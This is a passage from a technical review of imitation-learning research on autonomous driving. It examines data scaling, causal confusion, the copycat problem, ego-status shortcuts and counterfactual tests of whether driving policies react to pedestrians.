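The simplest way to get more emergencies is to record more driving and keep all of it. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a camera-based policy on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Open-loop error kept falling as they added data, but more and more slowly. From the fitted curve, they estimated that a further 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and 5 percent about 273,000. A larger network did better, and needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result.

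In simulation, the gains ended much earlier. The distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped growing at around 1 kilometer, after 256 hours of training data. But Naumann and colleagues did not measure emergencies, and their simulation used two highway scenarios with very little traffic, so it tested lane keeping. In the open-loop tests, the error in turns and lane changes was nearly twice the error in lane keeping, much as Kieto found for right turns.

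The other scaling studies report conflicting results for simulated driving and are no more informative about emergencies. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) used about 500,000 hours of data and found that closed-loop results keep improving with scale. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a cloned policy's collisions and other failures in simulation leveled off after about 20,000 training scenes. Zheng and colleagues, who had over 30,000 hours of data, found that their closed-loop safety score rose quickly, then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. All of these results are averages over mixed driving, so a plateau could appear whether or not performance in emergencies was still improving.

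Zheng and colleagues also tried changing the mix of data while keeping the total at 2 million examples. They added examples of two types of scenario that the policy handled badly. One type, which its label suggests is a merge from a side road onto a main road, began with 643 examples, or 0.03 percent of the data. With 2,569 examples, the policy's average distance from the human's path fell by about a quarter. The other type, apparently a lane change, went from 4,972 examples to 21,836, and the policy's error on it fell by a third.

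That is a large improvement for so little extra data. In the same study, overall error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188. At that rate, cutting error by a third takes about eight times as much data, which here would mean nearly 15 million extra examples instead of 17,000. The result may not carry over to emergencies, because merges and lane changes are maneuvers a driver chooses to make, and they tend to look alike. Zheng and colleagues also measured the improvement only in open-loop tests.

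### Manufacturing the missing mistakes

In an older experiment at Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018) created examples of the mistakes that their recordings lacked. Their abstract reports 30 million real examples, while the experiments section reports about 26 million. Both figures supposedly represent about 60 days of driving, which comes to 26 million examples at the system's time step of 0.2 seconds.

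The policy received a top-down drawing of the road and the surrounding traffic instead of camera images, which made the scene easy to alter. Bansal and colleagues shifted the car near the middle of a recorded path by up to half a meter in each direction, rotated it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. This extends Pomerleau's shifted images from single frames to whole paths. Some of the altered paths ran through other vehicles or off the road. The team kept these because the real data contained no collisions, and penalized any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects or off-road areas.

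They compared five versions of the policy in simulation, with 20 variations of each test.

| Training | Collisions with a parked car | Recovery after starting off-center on a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | About half | None |
| Altered paths added | About half | Only at lower speeds |
| Altered paths and penalties | About half | Only at lower speeds |
| The same, with the imitation loss at half weight | About half | All |
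| The same, with the imitation loss switched off for a random half of examples | 10 percent | All |

All five versions could follow a lane and stop for signs and red lights, so they differed only in the harder tests. Altered paths taught the policy to recover from being out of position, at least at lower speeds. Neither altered paths nor added penalties clearly changed how often it hit the parked car. Those collisions became uncommon only when, on half the examples, the policy had to satisfy the penalties but not match the recorded path, so much of its training was no longer imitation.

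The last version twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass a slow car, and the version with half-weight imitation did better there. The last version also had a higher open-loop error on ordinary recordings than plain cloning, although it drove far better.

Every synthetic collision in this experiment came from moving the policy's own car, and no other road user did anything unexpected. The results are good evidence about distribution shift that the policy itself causes, but little evidence about how it would respond to a child running into the road.

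### What Waymo's rare clips added

Waymo's newer dataset allows a more direct test. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a policy built on Gemini on the dataset's 2,037 training clips, which raised its score on similar scenes from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving it views from multiple cameras raised the score to 7.30, and having it sample several plans raised it to 7.39. So the rare clips helped about as much as either of two changes that added no new driving clips.

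How small a gain of 0.08 is depends on the score. For each test clip, human raters choose a critical moment and grade three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A policy's plan then gets credit for being close to one of the graded paths. If *s* is the path's grade and *d* is the plan's distance from it as a multiple of the allowed tolerance (sideways or lengthwise, whichever is worse), the credit is

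$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

The calculation uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at 3 and 5 seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4. At speeds of 11 meters per second or more, the tolerance at 3 seconds is 1 meter sideways and 4 meters lengthwise. A plan that is 1.2 meters to the side of a path graded 10 at 3 seconds scores 6.3 for that time.

The rater score can give full credit to more than one way of driving, whereas distance to the recorded path penalizes safe alternatives. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between the two measures across 19 entries on Waymo's public leaderboard. One entry had one of the smallest distance errors but a rater score well below most of the others, and another had the reverse.

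But the rater score can miss the difference between stopping in time and colliding. In the earlier example, the driver stopped 2 meters behind a stationary car, while the plan stopped 3 meters further on and hit it. At the speeds above, 3 meters is within the lengthwise tolerance, so if raters had given the driver's path a 10, the colliding plan would get a 10 too. A policy could therefore become much better at stopping in time with little change in its score. The experiment was also meant to check that the score behaves sensibly, and wasn't designed to measure the value of rare data. The gain of 0.08 is therefore weak evidence about whether such clips help.

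Comparing leaderboard entries doesn't settle this either, because they differ in too many ways. HMVLM, which was trained only on Waymo's clips, scored 7.74. AutoVLA, which was trained on the same clips and two other datasets, scored 7.56. Poutine had the highest score of the entries with a published report, 7.99, but it used the rater score itself as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked such plans more directly in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*. For 151 of Waymo's scenes, annotators compared a policy's plan with the recorded drive and judged whether the plan added any unsafe behavior. Plans from a reimplementation of Poutine did in 65 percent of scenes, compared with 51 percent for a planner called RAP, although the Poutine plans were closer to the recorded paths. Even among the plans with the highest rater scores, 40 percent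 added unsafe behavior.

These figures cover 32 kinds of threat, which include lapses in driving quality as well as real danger. Plans that added a collision threat were less common, at 17 percent for Poutine and 9 percent for RAP, though those are still high rates for driving. Sun and colleagues had no routine scenes for comparison, so the figures don't measure how much worse the planners do when a situation is rare.

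### Generated scenes and newer test sets

Developers could in principle generate any number of emergency scenes, but they don't always use generated data that way. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes 158,800 training scenes generated to fill gaps in the recorded data, and about 99 percent of them are for left and right turns.

In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) take footage of real rare events filmed with a single front camera and generate the missing side and rear views, so that a policy with six cameras can train on it. They fine-tuned Alpamayo R1 and tested it in simulation on complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. It collided in 58.8 percent of the tests before fine-tuning, and in between 0 and 5.6 percent after fine-tuning that included rare events. Generated views worked about as well as real ones.

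Most of that improvement doesn't seem to come from the rare events. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories had already reduced the collision rate to 11.1 percent. The percentages also fit a test set of about 18 scenes. If that was the size, adding the rare events reduced the number of collisions from two to one or none, which could easily be chance.

In *SPHINX* (2026), Do, Cao and colleagues describe a system that examines a policy's failures in simulation, generates new scenes aimed at the apparent weakness, and retrains the policy on them. They report consistent gains in robustness over other ways of generating scenes, but warn that retraining on generated scenes can improve a policy on a narrow set of cases without fixing the underlying weakness. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) points out that as a policy improves, its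 remaining failures become rarer, and a fixed set of generated scenes may not cover them.

Results on a new dataset from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology suggest that missing examples may be only part of the problem. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 uncommon scenarios over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometers per hour. As in Waymo's dataset, many of these aren't emergencies. The researchers tested existing models without further training. The best model, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06 on a score where values between 3 and 5 indicate faults such as ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. UniAD averaged 3.29.

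Several of the models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Depending on the model, the planned path omitted at least one of the stated actions in 50 to 97 percent of scenarios, and when the path and the stated actions differed, the stated actions were usually better. In one case, a model correctly wrote that its lane was closed ahead and that it would slow down and steer left, then planned to continue straight at the same speed. More recordings of closed lanes might not prevent this kind of failure, because the model already recognized the closure.

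## Experiments that trace failures to misleading cues

A network trained on driving recordings can usually predict a driver's actions from more than one cue. It might predict braking from a pedestrian in the road, or from something else that tends to be present when drivers brake. Causal confusion means relying on a cue that accompanies the driver's action but does not cause it. A policy with this fault could fail even in an emergency much like those in its training data, because it never learned to respond to the hazard itself.

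### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imaginary policies that learn from the same human driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on when the driver presses the brake. The other receives the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the recorded actions accurately, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

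A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In this example, an arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's braking, but none runs from the light to the braking. The light and the braking still occur together in the recordings because the driver pressed the brake a moment earlier, which turned on the light, and is still braking for the same pedestrian.

Testing the policy on held-out recordings doesn't expose the mistake. They come from the same driver, so the light is on during braking in those recordings too, and the policy predicts the driver's actions well. The mistake shows up when the policy drives the car, because its own actions then control the light. The policy brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so the car never brakes.

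An experimenter could also test whether the light causes braking by switching it on by hand while the road is empty. The human driver would keep going, which would show that it doesn't. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can predict the demonstrator's response to all such interventions only if it has learned the correct causal graph.

### Adding the previous action to the input

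To produce the effect in practice, de Haan and colleagues used five simple tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with identical networks on the same demonstrations. One policy saw the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a small digit on the game screen. The other received random noise instead of the extra number, or saw the game screen without the digit.

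Both policies predicted held-out actions with almost no error. With more demonstrations, the policy that was not given the previous action approached the demonstrator's score. The policy that was given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, this second policy had a lower error than the first on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played.

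These experiments show that an extra cue can cause this kind of failure, but the researchers added the cue themselves. For evidence from driving, they reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies with the same architecture in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the policies received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
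| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted the demonstrator better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. It seems weaker than that, because the collision counts vary widely and nobody changed the recent path during a drive to see whether the policy's action followed it.

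### Cars that stop and never restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes a clearer case, in which the misleading cue was not planted. The researchers trained policies in the CARLA simulator to copy a rule-based demonstrator. Each policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. They tested the policies on 25 trips in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A trip succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a collision.

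In the recordings, a car that is standing still at one moment is almost always still at the next, so a speed of zero is an excellent predictor of not pressing the throttle. But a policy that relies on this cue can't pull away after a stop, because its speed stays at zero until it presses the throttle. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted the trips that ran out of time after the car had stood still for at least eight seconds with no attempt to use the throttle.

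The share of such failures rose as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100. Most of the best results, including those in dense traffic, came from policies trained on only 10 hours. More driving of the same kind had strengthened the misleading correlation along with everything else the policies learned.

As a remedy, the researchers trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action, which encourages it to learn visual signs of how fast a car should be going. Some cars still failed to restart, but in an unfamiliar town and weather, the change raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic, the rate rose only from 54 to 56 percent.

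Two of their policies differed only in the random seed used in training. One tended to run into the back of other vehicles, while the other crashed less but often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. So the same recordings and objective can produce quite different braking, much as the invented policies A and B had similar average errors but opposite results in emergencies.

### Why repeating the last action looks so good

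*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of causal confusion called the copycat problem, in which a policy mostly repeats the action implied by its recent motion. This can keep a stopped car from pulling away, which is usually a nuisance, or keep a moving car going when it should stop, which is dangerous. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect the problem when the demonstrator's actions change little from one moment to the next and the policy's input reveals past actions. Two successive images may be enough to reveal them.

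Suppose a recording lasts 60 seconds at 15 frames per second, or 900 frames. The driver holds the throttle steady for 57 seconds, then the car ahead stops suddenly and the driver brakes for the last 3. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only on the frame where braking begins, so it is 99.9 percent accurate even though it uses no information about the road.

Even during the 3 seconds of the emergency, the rule gets 44 of 45 frames right, an error rate of about 2 percent. So a team could measure the error on emergency frames separately, as the theory seems to recommend, and still miss the problem. Recording more emergencies would not help much either, because each one would add 44 frames that the rule already gets right.

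In an open-loop test, a rule that repeats the last action appears to brake only one frame late, because by the next frame the last action is the human's braking. The delay is a fifteenth of a second, or 0.8 meters at 12 meters per second. In a closed-loop test, the last action is the policy's own. Since the policy hasn't braked, it has no braking to repeat, and the car hits the one in front at full speed.

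Real policies don't follow the rule exactly, and real driving is less steady. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the demonstrator's steering and acceleration, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed between frames in 100 hours of CARLA driving. The squared change was below 0.001 in 68.8 percent of frames, but it was 0.1 or more in 9.0 percent. Repeating the previous action would therefore be noticeably wrong in about one frame in eleven.

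Most changes of action are routine, such as pulling away at a green light, so the copycat problem should cause errors in ordinary driving too. It is worse in emergencies for two reasons. Before an ordinary stop, a driver usually eases off and then brakes gently, so the car's recent motion is already a sign that it will slow down. In an emergency, there is little or no such sign. Delay also matters more, because half a second makes hardly any difference at a green light, but at 12 meters per second it uses up 6 meters of the road left for stopping. The mathematical results allowed for errors to be concentrated in emergencies, and the copycat problem gives a reason to expect this.

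Wen and colleagues looked for the copycat problem in six simulated robot tasks. They cloned a demonstrator using the two most recent observations, then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. If the clone was mostly repeating itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the demonstrator's. They were in all six tasks, with a prediction error about 8 times lower in Hopper and 38 times lower in Humanoid. The more predictable a clone was compared with its demonstrator, the worse it tended to perform. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

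But past observations also contain useful information. In five of the six tasks, the policy with two observations scored higher than a policy with only one. Removing past observations would avoid the copycat problem, but the policy would no longer know how fast anything is moving.

### Remedies and their costs

De Haan and colleagues try to find the true causes of the expert's actions by experiment. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random subset in each example and marking which inputs are missing. With *n* inputs there are 2^*n* subsets, each a different guess at the causal graph. They then let the policy act using different subsets, record the total reward, and estimate which inputs raise the reward.

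In MountainCar and Hopper, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. In a second version, the demonstrator answers questions about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions. This version needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do as well, but the second version didn't work in the Atari games.

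The first version has to let wrong guesses control the car, which is acceptable only in simulation. The method may also be poorly suited to emergencies. If few episodes contain an emergency, an input that matters only in emergencies will barely affect the average reward, and the search could discard it. The method also needs inputs that represent causes and misleading cues separately. When the researchers mixed the inputs together in MountainCar, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial and error, and from −140 to −165 with questions to the demonstrator.

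Alongside the synthetic collisions in ChauffeurNet, Bansal and colleagues used a simpler remedy, hiding the car's past motion at random during training so the network couldn't always rely on it. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, randomly hiding inputs helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than interventions did, and in only one of the three Atari games. In Wen and colleagues' robot tasks, it did worse than ordinary cloning with past observations in five of six cases. Wen and colleagues suggest that the method works better when the misleading cue is a single input than when the cue is spread across many.

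Wen and colleagues' own method removes the previous action from what the network remembers. An encoder *E* turns recent observations into a set of features *e*, and a second network *F* predicts the current action from them. A third network *D*, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from the features and the current action. Leaving out a further penalty on the amount of information in the features, training solves

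$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t),a_t)-\alpha\,\ell(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\big]$$

where ℓ is the prediction error and α sets the adversary's influence. Training makes *D* as accurate as possible, while it pushes *E* toward features that leave *D* guessing. Because *D* already has the current action, *E* gains nothing by removing information that the current and previous actions share. It only has to remove what is left over.

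The method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper (the demonstrator scored 1,780) and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2D (the demonstrator scored 2,428), but only from 565 to 671 in Humanoid (the demonstrator scored 4,963). In Hopper, a version without the extra penalty had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning when predicting held-out actions, yet earned more than twice the reward. A team choosing between the two by open-loop error would have picked the worse one. Wen and colleagues also report that the method had not yet brought significant gains with images, which driving policies mostly use.

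Another option is to give extra weight to frames where the action changes. In the 60-second recording, the frame where braking begins would need a weight of 899 to count as much as all the others together. A program can calculate changes in action from the log, so nobody has to find the emergencies first, as they would to weight emergencies directly. However, most of the extra weight goes to routine changes and to any jerkiness in the driving. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes a related method, in which keeping frames where the training target changes can shrink a dataset without losing important information.

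Chuang and colleagues compared most of these remedies in CARLA and did not give any policy the car's speed. The table shows how many trips out of 100 succeeded in dense traffic, in a familiar town and familiar weather, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Successful trips | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 | None |
| Current and past images | 34.1 | None |
| Past images hidden at random | 35.6 | Loses some useful history |
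| Adversarial removal of the previous action | 31.2 | An adversary, which is hard to train on images |
| Extra weight where the action changes | 41.9 | A weighting rule |
| DAgger | 42.7 | 150,000 answers from the demonstrator |
| Separate prediction of the change in action | 52.0 | A second network |

The last row shows Chuang and colleagues' own method. One network receives the current and past images and learns to predict how much the action will change. Repeating the last action doesn't help with this, because it always means predicting no change. A second network chooses the action from the current image and the first network's internal features.

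It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the shortcut. When Chuang and colleagues trained the first network to predict the previous action instead, which should have encouraged copying, the policy still completed 47.0 trips. This version kept more than two thirds of the gain over ordinary cloning, so the two-network design may matter more than what the first network predicts. The success counts also don't separate crashes from trips that ran out of time, so the table doesn't show how many crashes each remedy prevented. In many of the ordinary policy's failures, the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted.

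Another of their tests provides more direct evidence of copying. They took frames in which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, then replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The ordinary policy now chose to stop in 40.88 percent of cases, although nothing in the scene called for it. Giving changes extra weight reduced this to 22.96 percent, and their own method reduced it to 16.18 percent. The researchers changed only the apparent motion, so that must have caused the difference in behavior. However, the test shows policies stopping when they should go, so a failure to stop for a pedestrian would need a different test.

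### Planning from the car's own speed

Newer policies plan a path several seconds ahead instead of choosing the next action, and many receive ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and recent path. Their equivalent of repeating the last action is continuing at the same speed and in the same direction. This shortcut is slightly easier to detect in training. If the driver brakes suddenly, the recorded three-second path includes the braking in up to 45 frames before it starts, so continuing at the same speed is wrong in all of those frames. But the hazard may not be visible yet in many of them.

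A planner can score well on open-loop tests through a shortcut that requires no information about other traffic. AD-MLP (2023) and Ego-MLP (2024), two small networks that receive no camera images, came close to camera-based planners on the standard open-loop test with nuScenes recordings. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) attribute the weak use of camera information partly to how simple most nuScenes driving is. Dauner and colleagues' small network also scored well on open-loop tests in nuPlan without information about other vehicles.

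Scoring plans by their distance from the human driver's position adds to the problem. At 12 meters per second, a plan that is 10 percent too fast is off by 3.6 meters, about the width of a lane, after three seconds. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, gives a related example in which a plan that stays in its lane at a different speed has a larger average error than one that swerves off the road. A planner can therefore score well mainly by getting the speed right, and ego status provides most of the information it needs to do that. This fault in the test doesn't prove that camera-based planners ignore their cameras.

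Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, checked more directly by giving planners a false speed. They blame the shortcut on designs that mix ego status into the camera features early, as VAD does. Their alternative has one branch that plans from the scene without ego status in its camera features, another that uses ego status, and a module that combines the two plans. The table gives driving scores out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA.

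| Speed given to the planner | VAD | Two-branch design |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Half the true speed | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| One and a half times the true speed | 22.78 | 29.88 |
| Zero | 14.63 | 19.91 |

These scores only weakly support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that their design relies much less on ego status. The new design leads by about 5 points whether the planner receives the true speed or a speed of zero, so most of its advantage seems to have little to do with false speeds. In open-loop tests, it was clearly more robust only when the planner received an absurd speed of 100 meters per second, where its average error was 5.06 meters, compared with 14.93 for VAD.

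A false speed would mislead even a planner that paid full attention to the scene, because any driver needs to know the car's speed to judge whether it can stop in time. Reliance on speed is harmful when the planner fails to change its plan as the scene changes, and a false speed doesn't test for that. Tang and colleagues do show one relevant case, in which VAD plans a path into a stopped vehicle and their design plans a way around it.

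Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame the recorded human paths as well as the inputs. These paths vary with driving style and small control errors that nothing in the scene explains, and they argue that training on this noise makes the true causes harder to learn. Their method replaces recorded points with nearby points on the lane's centerline and penalizes plans that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users.

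The resulting policy had a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive and a mean success rate of 48.64 percent, much better than a version of the same network trained purely by imitation. This doesn't establish that causal confusion was the problem, because a penalty for overlapping with other vehicles should reduce collisions whatever their cause. ChauffeurNet also improved when its training relied less on imitation and more on penalties.

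### A training recipe from November 2026

Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *DistillDrive* (2025) lists over-reliance on ego status among the faults of existing planners. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an open release whose whole training process is organized around avoiding shortcuts. Its policy has 68 million weights and was trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in less than a day on eight processors.

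KE:SAI explains late braking much as the copycat studies do. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a policy can predict most of what the driver does next by assuming the car's speed won't change. A policy that learns to do this keeps its speed when the car ahead slows down, and brakes too late.

The other shortcut is to steer toward target points, which mark the intended route 40, 60 and 80 meters ahead. This is easier than interpreting the images, so a policy may follow a point even when it lies off the road. But *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports that target points also help policies recover from steering errors, presumably because steering toward them brings a drifting car back toward its route.

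The recipe holds back both cues until the network has learned to manage without them:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to recognize the road and the objects on it from camera images, without planning a path.
2. In midtraining, KE:SAI adds a planner that receives the car's speed, and the policy learns to drive without target points.
3. In posttraining, the planner also receives target points, while the part of the network that processes images stays fixed. Each point is missing 91 percent of the time, so about three quarters of the examples have none at all (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

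The policy also receives a camera image from one second earlier. Past images were a source of the shortcut in the copycat studies, but here the earlier image lets the planner judge motion in the scene without relying on the car's speed reading.

With one set of weights, the policy performs about as well on six benchmarks as the best published policies trained by imitation alone and without tuning for a particular benchmark. It also outperforms Alpamayo 1 in the AlpaSim simulator, although NVIDIA trained that model on 80,000 hours of driving. KE:SAI reports that adding target points only in the last stage works better than providing them from the start with the same amount of computing. That comparison doesn't show how much delaying the speed input helps, or whether the policy brakes sooner in an emergency.

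## Tests that edit the scene and check whether the plan changes

Researchers can check whether a trained policy responds to a hazard, and they don't need to retrain it or put it on the road to do so. They take a real camera frame with a pedestrian near the car's path, erase the pedestrian from a copy, and run the policy on both. If the two plans are the same, the pedestrian had no effect on the plan, however closely the policy matches human driving on average.

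### Erasing a pedestrian

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to six publicly released policies. They cut the pedestrian out of the front camera image and used an image model to fill the gap with background. One policy also uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so they deleted the pedestrian's laser points too. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all the original images but in only 8.5 percent of the edited ones.

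They also made a darker, bluish version of each original frame to resemble night, with the pedestrian still in it. In their view, lighting shouldn't change where a car goes, so this edit shows roughly how much a plan changes for no good reason.

The main experiment used 246 scenes from Singapore. In most of them the recorded car was standing still, so ignoring the pedestrian did no harm. To create more situations that called for a reaction, the researchers ran each scene once with the recorded speed, once with 4 meters per second and once with 8. With six policies, this gave 4,428 cases.

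In 787 of these cases, the plan for the edited frame came within 1 meter of the person's actual position at some point in the next 2.5 seconds, after allowing for the width of the car and the person. The policy should have planned something different when the person was visible. Yang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance if the plan moved by at least 0.5 meters on average and its clearance from the person grew by at least 0.5 meters. Only 15 cases (1.9 percent) met both criteria. The median change in clearance was at most 0.03 meters for every policy.

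### When stopping reduces the average clearance

The figure of 1.9 percent may be too low, because clearance here is an average over the whole plan. Suppose a person is standing 8 meters ahead of a car moving at 8 meters per second. A plan that keeps the same speed runs into the person and ends 12 meters beyond them, so its average distance from the person is 5.2 meters. A plan that brakes hard and stops 3 meters short has an average distance of only 3.8 meters, because the car stays near the person. The stop would not count as avoidance. (At 4 meters per second, with the person 5 meters ahead, the measure works properly, and a similar stop raises the average from 2.5 to 3.3 meters.)

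Other measurements without this flaw also show little response to the edits. Braking for a pedestrian shortens the planned path, but the median planned distance changed by no more than 0.08 meters for any policy. On a second set of frames, from nuScenes, erasing the pedestrian barely changed how often the plans ran into the place where the person would be.

### The hazard-sensitivity score

On the nuScenes frames, Yang and colleagues also calculated a score for cases in which the plan for the edited frame came within 1 meter of the person:

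$$HS=\tfrac14\big[\Delta A+\Delta C+\Delta T+\tanh(\Delta S)\big]$$

Each Δ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian erased.

- *A* is 1 if the plan never touches the person and 0 if it does.
- *C* is the closest approach in meters, limited to between 0 and 1.
- *T* is the time until the plan comes within 1 meter of the person, as a share of 2.5 seconds, or 1 if it never does.
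- *S* is the average clearance in meters, and the tanh function squeezes its change into the range from −1 to 1.

A score of 0 means the plan was no safer overall with the pedestrian visible. The hard stop in the example would score 0.46, because the first three terms are 1, 1 and 0.72 but the average-clearance term is −0.88.

| Policy | Training | Planned distance relative to the human's | Hazard sensitivity | Plans that hit the person at 8 m/s (visible / erased) |
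|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Imitation | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDrive | Imitation | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| SimLingo | Imitation, in simulation only | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2% / 11.2% |

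When Yang and colleagues replaced the policy's plan with the human driver's recorded path, the score was 0.57. This is only a rough standard, because the human's path differs from the policy's for reasons other than the pedestrian, presumably including speed wherever the researchers gave the policy a different speed from the human's. But the policies also scored far below a simple hard stop, which scored 0.46.

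Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depended mainly on how far a policy planned to drive. DiffusionDrive hit few people partly because it planned to go only half as far as the human driver did. Distance wasn't the only factor, since AutoVLA hit the person almost three times as often as Alpamayo-1.5 even though they planned similar distances. AutoVLA also had the smallest open-loop error of the six policies on these frames, 0.68 meters, and erasing the pedestrian changed that error by only 0.02 meters.

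The night edit moved every policy's plan at least twice as far as erasing the pedestrian did. A large change could be reasonable, because the edit alters the whole image and a careful driver might well slow down in the dark. More worryingly, all three policies planned to drive faster in the darkened frames (DiffusionDrive by 37 percent, SimLingo by 16 percent and LTF by 12 percent) and to pass closer to the pedestrian.

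### What the test leaves out

The edits themselves probably had little effect on the result. Traces of the pedestrian remained in fewer than one image in ten. The policy may still have responded to those traces, in which case the test would have missed some real reactions to pedestrians. When the researchers pasted similar patches of background onto empty road, the plans moved 5 to 17 percent as much as they did when the researchers removed a pedestrian.

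The substituted speeds are a bigger concern. AutoVLA receives four successive frames from each camera, and in most scenes these would show the car standing still while the speed input was 8 meters per second. A policy might reasonably respond oddly to that contradiction. At the recorded speeds alone, 53 cases called for a reaction and one produced a genuine avoidance. That is the same rate, but 53 cases from six policies are too few to say much about any one policy.

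The test is also open-loop. Each plan covers 2.5 seconds, but a real car would replace it many times within that time. A policy whose plan runs through a pedestrian might produce a better one a few frames later, in time to stop. SimLingo has a further handicap because it learned only from simulated images, and this test uses real ones.

Few of the scenes were emergencies when recorded, although the substituted speeds made some more urgent. Yang and colleagues estimate the braking needed as *v*²/(2(*d* − 2)), where *v* is the speed and *d* the distance to the person in meters. For someone 7 meters away, a car traveling at 4 meters per second needs gentle braking of 1.6 meters per second squared, while one traveling at 8 needs hard braking of 6.4. If the policies reacted mainly to urgent danger, their hazard sensitivity should rise with the braking needed. The rank correlation between sensitivity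 and braking was negative for five policies and 0.23 for DiffusionDriveV2. But it was only 0.13 for the human paths, and the policies' sensitivity scores are so close to zero that there is little variation to explain.

The study gives good evidence that these policies' plans respond weakly to a pedestrian in the way. It doesn't show that the weakness is worse in emergencies, because it has no matching test of a routine hazard, such as a slow car ahead.

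### How much of this is due to imitation

Three of the six policies had training beyond imitation, so their faults can't be attributed to imitation alone. *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from DiffusionDrive's imitation-trained weights and added reinforcement learning. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also describes a reinforcement-learning stage, although Yang and colleagues identify the released weights only by their training data. The description of Alpamayo-1.5's training comes from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026).

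Zou and colleagues point to a weakness of imitation in DiffusionDrive, which generates several candidate paths for each scene, such as turning or going straight. The recording contains only one human path, so training corrects the candidate nearest to it. Imitation leaves the shape of the others unchanged, even if they lead to a collision, whereas reinforcement learning can score all the candidates.

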